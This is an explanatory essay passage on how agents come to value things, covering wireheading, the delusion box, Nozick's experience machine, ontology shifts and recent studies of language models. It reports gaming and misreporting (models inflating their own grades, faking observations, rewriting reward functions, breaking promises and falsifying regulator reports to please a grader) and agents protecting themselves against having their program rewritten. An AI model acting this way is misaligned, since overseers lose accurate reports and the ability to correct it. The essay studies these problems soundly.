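Another way to make an agent's values more flexible is to let the reward depend on what the agent currently needs. In *Hedonic Value*, Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013) simulated an agent with internal levels of nutrition, stamina and restlessness. It could eat, rest or interact with objects, and each action corrected one level. The reward was based on how much an action reduced the agent's overall deficit, so eating brought no reward when the agent was already full.

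The simulation ran 20 times in each of three environments. In the first, every object could serve any need. The agent learned to deal with its most urgent need first, and its choices matched that strategy 72 percent of the time, which is close to the maximum because it made 20 percent of its choices at random. In the second, most objects served only some needs, and the match was about 65 percent. In the third, useful objects were scarce, each served only one need, and the agent mostly took whatever the nearest object offered. It needed an average of 26 actions to satisfy all its needs there, compared with 11 in the first environment and 18 in the second.

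The agent therefore adapted sensibly to its surroundings, but it is less clear that the reward formula caused this. Cos and colleagues argue that an agent with a fixed reward for eating would eat compulsively and neglect its other needs. That is plausible, but they did not run such an agent for comparison. If each object serves only one need and objects are hard to find, many learning agents would probably learn to use whatever they find.

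The formula also has an odd feature. Apart from an adjustment for how scarce objects are, the reward for reducing a single deficit is:

reward = (deficit before − deficit after) / deficit after

If a meal reduces hunger from 0.9 to 0.8, the reward is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125. If the same meal reduces hunger from 0.2 to 0.1, the reward is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1. The nearly satisfied agent gets eight times as much reward as the starving one, whereas most people enjoy food more when they are hungry.

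Dividing by the remaining deficit could also bring back the problem of the shuttling robot. If the deficit drifts from 0.1 up to 0.2, the agent loses 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, and if it then eats and returns to 0.1, it gains 1. Even with that gain discounted to 0.9, the agent has a net gain of 0.4, so it could increase its reward by repeatedly letting itself get slightly hungry. (Cos and colleagues ended each training cycle once the agent had satisfied its needs, which limits this.) Without the division, the agent would lose 0.1 and then gain 0.1, so repeating the loop would give it no net gain. A designer who wants to base rewards on changes in need should therefore check how much total reward the agent would get by leaving a state and returning to it.

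Even a better formula would not let the agent pass the test with the salt-deprived rats. Its stored values reflect only the needs it has had a chance to learn about, so it would have to discover from experience what satisfied a new kind of need.

### How specific should built-in values be?

Some researchers doubt that a designer should build in a separate system for judging what is good. *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*, by Rohde and Di Paolo of the University of Sussex, discusses a trade-off that it credits to Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier. An agent with a very specific value system won't be flexible, but a very general value system won't constrain the agent's behaviour enough. For example, a reward for stopping on a particular floor tile next to the dock becomes useless when somebody moves the dock. A reward for "a well-run office" would still apply after the move, but it would hardly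 help a new robot decide whether to turn left or right.

They also quote the psychologist Julie Rutkowska, who asked whether a value system is a "vestigial ghost in the machine". The worry is that the designer has kept a small controller inside the agent that judges everything by criteria fixed in advance and works only in situations the designer foresaw.

Rohde and Di Paolo used simulated evolution to produce a two-wheeled robot that drove towards lights and estimated how close it was to them. It had an on/off light sensor on each side. Its estimate was about 0.8 when only the left sensor was on, about 0.5 when both were on, and close to 0 otherwise. These estimates were very accurate because of how the robot moved. It turned until it found the light, drove towards it, and then circled it with the light on its left.

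Rohde and Di Paolo then used this estimate as the only standard of success while evolution continued to adjust the connections between the robot's sensors and wheels. The robot quickly got worse at finding lights, and after 50 generations it was avoiding them. To get a high estimate, the robot had only ever needed to have a light on its left and not on its right. Once its way of moving began to change, it could do this without going near the light.

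This is a good warning about signals that indicate success only while an agent behaves in its usual way. It is weaker evidence against built-in values in general, since evolution had fitted this signal to one style of driving. A sensor that measured the distance to the light directly would have kept its meaning when the robot's movements changed, and a battery gauge shows the same charge however the robot gets to the dock. (Gauges can still wear out, and an agent may find ways to interfere with them.)

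Rohde and Di Paolo also object that an agent with fixed criteria can't acquire new values. That is true of its final values, but it can still derive instrumental values for things its designer never imagined, as in Drescher's scheme. So the designer can often avoid making the agent too rigid by attaching final value to something late in the chain and letting the agent work out the value of the earlier steps. But the agent then gets less guidance while it is learning.

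### Rewards from effects in the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent reinforcement learning researchers, made a proposal of this kind in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems will have to learn mainly from their own experience, and that their rewards should come from measured effects in the world instead of "human prejudgement", by which they mean people rating a system's proposed actions without seeing the results. Their examples of such effects include a user's health measurements, exam results and carbon dioxide levels. Physics World reported that Silver told the Heidelberg Laureate Forum that giving AI the knowledge people already have does not answer the deepest question, which is how AI can learn to solve problems for itself. According to *Learning from experience* (2026), Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence,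 a company based on this idea.

A prejudged rating works much like the bonus for reaching the dock. Suppose an AI tutor earns a reward based on how teachers rate its lesson plans. The teachers rate each plan by the results they expect, so they may give a low score to a new method that looks strange but works well, and the tutor will learn not to use it. A tutor rewarded for its students' exam results could discover that the method works.

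But the tutor would have to wait much longer for its reward. If the exam is 100 days away and γ is 0.9 per day, a result worth 10 is worth only about 0.0003 today. Raising γ to 0.999 increases this to about 9, but the tutor still has to work out which of its hundred lessons made the difference. It would need good stored estimates, or a good model of how students learn, to judge its lessons before the result arrives.

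Measured effects also leave out things the designer cares about. A tutor rewarded only for exam results might drill its students until they hated the subject, and a system rewarded for lower carbon dioxide might cut off the electricity to a hospital. Neither would need to tamper with the measurement. Silver and Sutton suggest that people's feedback could adjust which measurements count, so that the system would change its behavior when its users showed concern.

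The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that the most powerful future systems may be reinforcement learning agents, but strongly disagrees that anyone knows, even in outline, how to make them follow instructions or care about people. In the comments, he explains that he, Silver and Sutton all have in mind systems in which reinforcement learning is much more central than in language models such as OpenAI's o3. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that mistakes in specifying what we want will become a serious problem again in such systems, because programmers write reward functions in code rather than natural language.

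That argument is weaker than it looks, because programmers can already use language models to bridge the gap. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* describes work that uses ordinary-language descriptions as reward signals, and other work that derives rewards from a language model's preferences. A designer could ask such a model whether cutting off a hospital's electricity is an acceptable way to reduce emissions. However, the model's answer would draw on what people have written, so it would bring back the human prejudgement that Silver and Sutton want to leave behind. Some prejudgement is probably worth keeping when the alternative is to wait for the harm and measure it.

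Byrnes is more interested in the rewards that evolution built into people, which he thinks include a drive to feel liked and admired as well as food and the avoidance of pain. A captured revolutionary who refuses to give up a secret under torture may be responding to that drive rather than acting against all reward. Byrnes thinks it would probably help to understand these social drives well enough to build something like them into AI, though he does not offer this as a complete plan. One commenter asked what would stop a group of such agents from just admiring one another as much as possible. Byrnes replied that he could not answer with full confidence because he does not yet understand everything about human social instincts. A designer would also have to decide who the agents should care about since, as Byrnes points out, people can feel friendship and compassion for other people, animals,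 AI systems or even teddy bears.

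## What goes wrong when the final ends are the agent's own sensor readings?

Rewarding an agent for measured effects works only while the measurements are right. Suppose the delivery robot gets a reward of 1 at each step when its gauge shows the battery above 80 percent, and a loose wire makes the gauge show 100 percent all day. The robot collects the full reward at every step until the battery runs out, and if it values the reading for its own sake, the false reading is as good to it as a true one.

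"Sensed state" could mean the charge in the battery, which the gauge registers, or the reading on the gauge. As long as the gauge keeps working, a robot behaves the same way whichever it values. But it has a reason to break a working gauge if it values the reading, and to get a faulty one repaired if it values the charge.

Suppose the staff switch on the dock only after each round of deliveries, so the battery drops below 80 percent on every fifth step. The robot could instead jam its gauge at 100 percent and stay where it is. The battery would then be above 80 percent for two more steps and flat after fifty, which ends the run. With γ at 0.9, the plans compare as follows:

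| Plan | Value if the reward is for the reading | Value if the reward is for the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| Jam the gauge and stay put | 9.95 | 1.9 |
| Jam the gauge and keep working | 10 | 8.4 at best |

The robot that values the reading should jam the gauge. It still has a reason to charge, because a flat battery ends its rewards, but charging now adds only 0.05. The robot that values charge gains nothing by jamming the gauge and may do worse, because it would no longer know when to visit the dock.

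Researchers call this kind of tampering "wireheading", after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains through a wire.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a thought experiment in which everything an agent observes first passes through a "delusion box". The agent can program the box to change these observations in any way, but at the start the box changes nothing. The agents are idealised planners based on AIXI, a theoretical design that considers every computable world consistent with its experience. No real computer could run them, but they help us work out what an agent would do if it pursued its ends as well as possible.

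Ring and Orseau compare four agents that differ in what they value:

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward that arrives with its observations | Yes, to give itself the maximum reward |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a set goal, the sooner the better | Yes, to produce those observations at once |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
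| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Not consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it gives to this, let 1 be the maximum reward, and let r be the average reward it expects from honest work if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least p × 1. Honest work is worth at most p × r + (1 − p) × 1, if we generously assume that it would earn the maximum in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

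p > 1 / (2 − r)

If honest work earns 0.8 per step, this is 1 / 1.2, or about 83 percent.

The goal-seeking agent may need much less confidence in the box, because the value of its goal halves with every step of delay. Suppose it can meet the goal with two faked observations or with twelve steps of real work. The faked goal is worth 2⁻² and the real one 2⁻¹², so the box is the better choice once its probability exceeds 2⁻¹⁰, about one in a thousand. Ring and Orseau define this agent's goal in terms of observations alone, although the agent sounds as if it cares about the world.

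The knowledge-seeking agent also depends on its observations, but it gains little from the box. It already knows the program it has given the box, so the output gives it no new information about the world behind the box. It may try the box, but using the box constantly would block the observations it seeks.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Its end is hard to fake, which protects it from one kind of cheating. But the conclusion is hard to accept, because we usually want an agent to do something other than learn. A knowledge-seeking delivery robot might drop parcels down the stairs to see how they land, or spend its days watching static on an untuned television, since every unpredictable flicker rules out some possible worlds.

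An agent that tampers with its readings may still act to protect itself. In a second version of the thought experiment, the world can rewrite the agent's program, and the agent may then lose control of the box and its stream of perfect rewards. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simple conditions, a reinforcement-learning agent's best strategy is then the same as that of an agent whose only purpose is to preserve its own program. A robot with a jammed gauge would likewise have a reason to watch out for technicians. The reinforcement-learning agent can fake its reward and still see the rest of the world accurately, but the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have a harder choice because they have to replace the observations that would warn them of danger.

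### The experience machine

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar problem about people. He imagined an "experience machine" that could make someone's life seem any way they chose, without their knowing they were in it. If people ultimately value only how their lives feel, it is hard to see why they should refuse to enter it.

Pollock has to answer this because he thinks people's evaluations rest on situation-liking. He imagines wanting to construct a unified field theory of physics, which is beyond his ability. The machine could make him believe he had succeeded, and he would be content. But he wants to construct the theory, not just to think he has.

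His solution is to correct the liking for false and missing beliefs. How much an agent likes its situation is a reason to value the situation to that degree. If the agent learns that it was misinformed, it should set this reason aside and ask how much it would like the situation if it knew the truth. Suppose Pollock likes his ordinary life at 3 and would like life in the machine at 8, but would like it at only 1 if he knew what was happening to him. He should stay out of the machine because the corrected value of 1 is less than 3, whereas the uncorrected value of 8 would have led him to enter.

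He has to make this comparison before he enters. Once inside, he would have no idea that his liking of 8 needed correcting.

The corrected liking is not a sensed state. In the machine, he would feel a liking of 8, not the corrected 1, because the 1 is only how he *would* feel if he knew something he doesn't know. Two situations could feel identical to him and still have different corrected values, depending on whether he had really constructed the theory. With the correction, the chain of evaluations therefore ends in a fact about the world, at least for things he likes because of what he believes. His capacity for liking still explains why the theory matters to him, but what he values is having the theory.

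We could insist that he really values "being in a situation I would like if I knew the truth". This is still a fact about his whole situation, including parts he can't sense.

The correction has less effect on likings that don't depend on beliefs, such as those from hunger or pain. Suppose a pill would make him like any situation at 8, and he takes it knowing exactly what it does. He has no false beliefs to correct, so his liking stays at 8 even if he spends the rest of his life staring at a wall.

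To rule out the pill, we also have to say whether the agent's present or future likings count. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) distinguishes agents that judge the future by their current utility function from "hedonistic" agents, which judge it by whatever function they will have by then. Suppose the delivery robot could rewrite its own ratings so that an idle minute scores 100. A hedonistic robot would do it, because its future self would rate every idle minute that highly. A robot that judges by its present ratings would leave them alone, because it would foresee many idle minutes and few deliveries.

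Judging a change by present ratings isn't enough if the robot can't foresee how the change would affect it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* calls such agents "ignorant". An ignorant robot might accept the new ratings as a harmless update because it assumes it would keep delivering parcels as before.

Under a similar rule for people, Pollock should judge life on the pill by the likings he has before taking it. This gives the right answer about the pill, but it is too strict in general. Someone who dislikes opera may reasonably take a course in it because they expect to come to like it. It is hard to say why learning to like opera is better than taking a pill to like everything, and the correction for false beliefs doesn't explain the difference.

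### Valuing the battery instead of the gauge

A designer can avoid much of this trouble by giving the agent ends outside itself from the start. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), the AI researcher Daniel Dewey (not John Dewey, who wrote about ends and means) argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise reward, which does not match human goals. He proposes agents that calculate the value of outcomes for themselves. If the designer can't say exactly what is valuable, the agent weights several possible utility functions by the evidence for each.

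Suppose the delivery robot thinks there is a 30 percent chance that customers want parcels left at the door and a 70 percent chance that they want them handed over in person, and that getting this right is worth 10. Leaving a parcel at the door is then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, and handing it over is worth 7. The robot can now treat the "satisfied" button as evidence of what customers want instead of as a reward. It would have no reason to press the button itself, because doing so would teach it nothing about customers. But this works only if the designer has told it correctly what counts as evidence. If the robot treats every press, even its own, as proof that it is doing the right thing, it again has a reason to press the button itself.

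*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes that an agent first learn a model of the world from its observations and actions, and then calculate value from the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard gives his dogs as an example. They are out of sight, and since he can't hear them, he believes they are resting in the kitchen. He cares about their happiness and judges that they are reasonably happy, although he isn't observing them. If he watches a film in the evening, he will see many things that aren't happening, but they won't change his view of how the dogs are.

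To test the idea, Hibbard describes a small world with three yes-or-no variables. They change at every step by fixed rules, except that one of them has a 1 percent chance each time of taking the opposite value. The agent can see two of the variables, and it scores a point whenever its guess matches the third. It can also overwrite what it sees, so it has a delusion box.

After learning the rules in training, the agent can work out the hidden variable from what it saw one step earlier, and it guesses right every time. If it overwrites its observations, it can only predict from the rules alone. Its guesses would be right 99 percent of the time at first, but the exceptions it misses would add up, and its accuracy would fall towards 50 percent. Hibbard proves that the agent will therefore leave its observations alone. Similarly, a robot that values charge needs to know when to visit the dock,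 so an accurate gauge is useful to it.

The proof covers only this example, and Hibbard doesn't claim to have proved the same for a broad class of agents. The proof also depends on the agent's need for new information. If the world were perfectly predictable, an agent with a perfect model would have no need to keep watching, so it would neither gain nor lose by deluding itself.

Someone might object that this agent still values something inside itself, since Hibbard's formula refers to a variable in the agent's model, not to the variable in the world. On this objection, the robot could leave the gauge alone and edit its model to show a full battery.

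Whether a robot will tamper with its own model of the world depends on how it scores its plans. Suppose that its model currently puts the battery at 30 percent, and the robot considers editing that figure to 100 percent. If it scores plans by what the charge will be, the edit is pointless, because its present model predicts that the charge will still be about 30 percent. If it scores plans by what its model will show after the edit, it will make the edit. A robot that uses the first method values the battery's charge, while one that uses the second still values a reading, which is now stored in its memory instead of on its gauge. Both robots can have the same model and the same sensors, so giving an agent a model of the world doesn't by itself give it ends in the world.

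A robot that values its actual charge can still misjudge that charge. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard accepts that his method needs an accurate model, but replies that agents with bad models will have simpler problems than wireheading. For example, he says he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply is fair for ordinary mistakes, which an agent usually has reason to avoid and correct. But the robot with the jammed gauge has no reason to correct its false reading, because it wants that reading.

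### When the agent's categories change

The designer also has to connect the agent's values to a model that doesn't exist yet. Hibbard suggests writing a description, such as "John Smith is healthy", and letting the agent find what matches it in its learned model. The description might match nothing, or several things. Even if the description matches correctly at first, the agent may later replace that part of the model as it learns.

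*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens to an agent's values when its "ontology", the set of things and states that its model contains, changes. The old values may no longer refer to anything. In de Blanc's example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its designer defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is unclear what it should try to do.

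A value attached to a sensor reading still applies when the agent's beliefs change. A robot's gauge will show a number between 0 and 100 whatever the robot comes to believe about chemistry. De Blanc considers attaching values to readings but rejects the idea, because designers care about what an agent does to the world, and a reward signal only stands in for that. Valuing readings also gives the agent a reason to tamper with its sensors. Attaching values to the world removes that reason, but those values may need translating whenever the agent learns something fundamental.

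De Blanc proposes a way to translate them. The agent looks for a mapping from each state in its new model to the states in its old model that it most resembles. Two states resemble each other if the agent's actions have similar effects in both and it would see similar things in both. The value of a new state *x* is then the average value of the old states *y*, weighted by how well they correspond:

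new value of x = sum over all y of [ weight of y for x × old value of y ]

He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to be at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the places in between look alike. It then discovers that there are five places. After ten attempts from random starting points, the best mapping that his program found was roughly this:

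| Place in the new model | Matching place in the old model | New value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a weight of about half each | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. It does not value its readings, but they help it to translate its values because they are the same in both models.

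This example is easy because the valued place has an obvious counterpart. If the agent had instead given a value of 10 to the third of the four places, the mapping would give 10 to the new fourth place and about 5 to the new third place. An agent that valued the third place only because a customer's door was there could look for the door and work out the value again, but one that valued the place for its own sake could rely only on the mapping.

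The method also preserves any carelessness in the original values. If the delivery robot's old model classified parcels left outside a door as "delivered", the mapping would assign them the same value as parcels handed to a person. The designer may have wanted only parcels handed to a person to count, but nothing in the old model records this.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a limited number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes. *Values*, an introductory essay on the theory of agents, points out that two agents in the same world will usually have different models. An AI system meant to share people's values would therefore need a way to translate them even if its own model never changed.

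### Tampering with measurements in practice

Ring and Orseau's agents are theoretical, but Africa and Ting (2025) tested whether language models interfere with the way their success is measured. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, they trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the model's grade was its reward, while in another the model still graded itself but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

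The three tasks were judging whether film reviews were positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in a sentence. The effect was largest for the summaries. When the grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. On average the grades were about 0.92 higher than the accuracy, compared with about 0.55 when the grades didn't count.

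The gap of 0.55 is hard to interpret because accuracy was measured by how closely a summary's wording matched a reference summary. A good summary in different words would score badly, so a model could give itself a fair grade and still appear overconfident. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, since the models graded themselves the same way in both. Tying the reward to the grade made the grades less accurate but did not always stop the models from learning the task. Mistral-7B still got about 75 percent of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

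These models needed no ingenuity to tamper with the measurement, because all they had to do was write a higher number. The experiment is therefore a good test of what happens when a system controls its own reward, but a poor guide to how often a system would go looking for such control. (Whether a model trained this way comes to value the grade for itself is a separate question.)

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used a simple game in which an agent should water tomatoes but can also make all the tomatoes look watered. They recorded an "observed" reward based on how the tomatoes looked and a "hidden" reward based on how many really were watered. These are the averages over 100 games:

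| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |

Çağatan and Zhao say that the large gaps for the two GPT models are consistent with exploiting the observations. But the instructions didn't include the goal or the scoring method, so a model exploring the game could have changed how the tomatoes looked by accident. A model that had set out to fake its observations should have come much closer to the highest possible observed reward, about 55. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model the goal of a different game, a boat race, its hidden score rose from about −9 to 22, still well short of the maximum of about 45. They did not repeat this check with the tomatoes.

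More realistic tasks give lower rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on office-style computing tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. The models exploited shortcuts in between 0 percent of runs (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 13.9 percent (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). Thaman counted six kinds of shortcut, and only one was changing the code or files that determine the score, so these figures are upper limits on how often the models tampered with the measurement.

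DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's basic design and early training, took shortcuts in only 0.6 percent of runs. The main difference between the models is that DeepSeek-V3's developers relied much less on reinforcement learning in later training. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages shortcuts, although their later training also differed in other ways.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and finds consistent but weak evidence that models exploit their rewards. In one, from 2024, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1 percent of cases, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. The review's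 main doubt is whether models would do the same without such artificial training.

Designers can also make measurements harder to tamper with. In Thaman's tests, simple changes to the computing environment cut the rate of shortcuts by 88 percent without reducing the models' success at the tasks. Such changes remove opportunities to tamper but don't change the agent's ends. If the delivery robot valued the reading on its gauge, a locked cover would stop it from tampering only until it found another way to change the reading.

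## Does training on a reward signal make that signal the model's end?

Africa and Ting's models learned to inflate their own grades when the grade was their reward, but we can't tell from this whether they came to want high grades. The same question arises for the delivery robot. If we reward it at every step when its gauge reads above 80 percent, will it come to value that reading for its own sake?

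A robot that predicts the total reward from each plan and picks the plan with the highest total does have reward as its end, because we built it to compare plans by that number. Many trained systems, including most language models, don't choose this way. Their developers use reward to change the system during training, which doesn't by itself tell us what the changed system pursues.

### Reward as a trainer

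Imagine that a neural network controls the robot. The network contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how likely the robot is to take each action. In a common family of methods called policy gradient, the robot acts, and a separate training program then adjusts the parameters to make rewarded actions more likely. For a single parameter θ (theta), the simplest version of the rule is:

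change in θ = learning rate × reward × slope of log P(action taken)

The slope measures how much a small increase in θ would raise the logarithm of the action's probability. Suppose the robot comes to a junction with the dock on its left, and turns left with probability 1 / (1 + e^−θ). If θ starts at 0, this probability is initially 50 percent. The slope for a left turn is 1 − P(left). If the learning rate is 1 and a left turn earns a reward of 1, the first left turn raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62 percent. A second left turn raises the probability to 71 percent. Right turns earn no reward, so they leave θ unchanged.

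The training program uses the reward, but the network doesn't use it to choose a turn. If we deleted the training program, the robot would keep turning left just as often. It might only have a habit of turning left and not value anything.

In a larger network, training could also produce ratings and plans, but the reward doesn't determine what they are about, because several ends can lead to the same rewarded actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a well-known example in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Its behaviour in training was equally consistent with three ends: the coin, the right-hand end and the reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal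 Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, put agents from more than 100 different training sequences into more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and identify salient features as one driver of the agents' behaviour there.

The AI researcher Alex Turner built an argument on this distinction in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), when many people expected very capable agents to aim at reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. If we rewarded an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza whenever it could get the reward anyway. Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning won't produce agents that mainly value their reward signal, because rewards "chisel" ways of thinking into the network.

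The argument shows that a trained agent need not value its reward. It is less convincing as evidence that the agent will not value it, because some of the thinking that leads to reward is about reward, and training strengthens that thinking too.

Turner's argument is stronger for tampering that an agent has never tried. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that training can't make a trait more or less common if none of the available actions display it. If the robot never jammed its gauge during training, it never got a reward for jamming it. It might still jam the gauge later, but only because something else it learned carried over to the new situation.

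In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the world to plan. An online discussion, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, reports the writer Gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Both can be right, because a planner that scores its plans by predicted reward aims at reward, as do the theoretical agents with delusion boxes, while the robot at the junction doesn't.

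### How innate signals could train learned values

People seem to fall between these cases. Steven Byrnes, who doubted that Silver and Sutton knew how to make their agents care about people, has a theory of how the brain's built-in signals shape what people want. (He presents it as his own view and not as settled neuroscience.) He thinks one part of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch, while genes largely hard-wire another part, including the brainstem. Decisions then work like this:

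1. The learning part produces a thought, such as "I'll go to the gym".
2. Hundreds or thousands of small predictors score the thought. Each one has learned to predict a particular innate signal, such as a sweet taste.
3. Hard-wired circuits combine these scores with information from the body, such as pain or hunger, and give the thought an overall valence.
4. If the valence is good, the thought persists and can control behaviour. If it is bad, the brain drops the thought and tries another, such as "I'll go to the café".

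This would solve Pollock's problem about concepts. Genes can't refer to cafés, because a newborn has no concept of a café, but the predictors can use any concept the brain learns later. In one of Byrnes's examples, the thought of kittens shivering in the rain comes to predict crying.

On this account, innate signals train the brain, and the resulting values attach to concepts. A woman who wants to go to the café may be thinking about the café and her friends there, not about any signal in her brainstem. If someone offered her a pill that would produce the same signals, her brain would have to evaluate the thought of taking it, and she might well find that thought repellent.

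Her desire would probably fade if her visits to the café stopped being pleasant. That would not show that she had only wanted the café for the pleasant signals, because unpleasant visits also retrain her brain, and retraining can change what someone values for its own sake. A better test would be to tell her the night before that the visit will be unpleasant. If she loses interest at once, her desire depended on the pleasure she expected. If she still wants to go, and stops wanting to only after several bad visits, then the signals trained her desire but were not what she wanted.

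This complicates the test of breaking a link in the chain to see whether the behaviour changes. If the robot stops visiting the dock after we disconnect its charger, we need to know whether it has learned that the charger no longer works or whether training has changed its values. A language model is easier to test because its developers usually freeze its parameters before release. If new information in a conversation then changes what the model does, the change can't be due to further training on reward.

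### Do language models value means as means?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for evaluation chains in language models. They repeatedly asked each model which of two situations it preferred, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and fitted a number, called a utility, to each situation. These utilities described the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of situations contained a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

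To find out whether models value some situations for what they lead to, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two possible endings. Suppose the starting states are working hard and coasting, and the endings are getting promoted and being passed over. If hard work brings a 70 percent chance of promotion and coasting brings 20 percent, then a value function gives:

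V(working hard) = 0.7 × R(promoted) + 0.3 × R(passed over)

V(coasting) = 0.2 × R(promoted) + 0.8 × R(passed over)

With rewards of 10 for promotion and 0 for being passed over, working hard is worth 7 and coasting is worth 2. A model whose utilities for the four states are 10, 0, 7 and 2 fits this value function exactly. If it instead gave 2 to working hard and 7 to coasting, no choice of rewards would fit its utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call the distance between a model's utilities and the closest value function its "instrumentality loss".

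This loss fell substantially as models became more capable, measured by a standard exam of general knowledge. It was much higher when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion *less* likely. The capable models' preferences therefore follow realistic probabilities of one thing leading to another, and the good fit is not just a result of having two rewards to adjust.

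But a preference that fits the consequences may still be final. We saw earlier that a robot with a reward of 9 for being charged would rate the dock as highly as a robot that valued charge only for the sake of deliveries. Similarly, a model could have learned from human writing that promotion is good and, separately, that hard work is good. People tend to praise things that lead to good results, so the model's utilities would look like a value function even if neither rating depended on the other.

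Training on people's judgments could have the same effect. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want for itself with what they want as a means, because people's beliefs about how to reach their goals distort the rewards. A rater who thinks that hard work leads to success may reward a model for recommending it, and the model may learn to rate hard work highly whether or not it leads to success.

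A researcher could test whether a model prefers hard work only because it leads to promotion by describing a company that promotes people by lottery. If the model no longer prefers working hard there, its preference depended on promotion. If it still does, it may value hard work for itself or for some other benefit, such as learning a skill, so the researcher would also have to describe cases where hard work doesn't bring those benefits.

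Answers to survey questions might also have little to do with what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues checked this with open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time, which is well above chance but leaves many choices that the utilities don't explain.

### Siding with the grader

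During training, a language model's reward usually comes from a grader, an automated process that scores its outputs. A model whose goal is the grader's approval and a model whose goal is to do what its developers intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what they intended. To tell these goals apart, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader.

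They took two copies of a model and trained both on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, these described a grader that prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and an OpenAI leadership that prefers ordinary loops. For the other copy, the preferences were the other way round. None of the documents showed a model obeying anyone. The researchers then gave both copies programming tasks and calculated:

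gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when leadership prefers them

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two preferences need to conflict because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the others shared it. A model that used comprehensions in those trials might therefore have done so to please its users.

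Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run against all three, while the gaps among those three changed much less. The growth was clear for short Python problems but small and uneven in some other settings.

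They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | When it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

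In each case, the documents described leaders who preferred the opposite. The late model's rate was close to the 87 percent before it saw any of the documents, so the large difference came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

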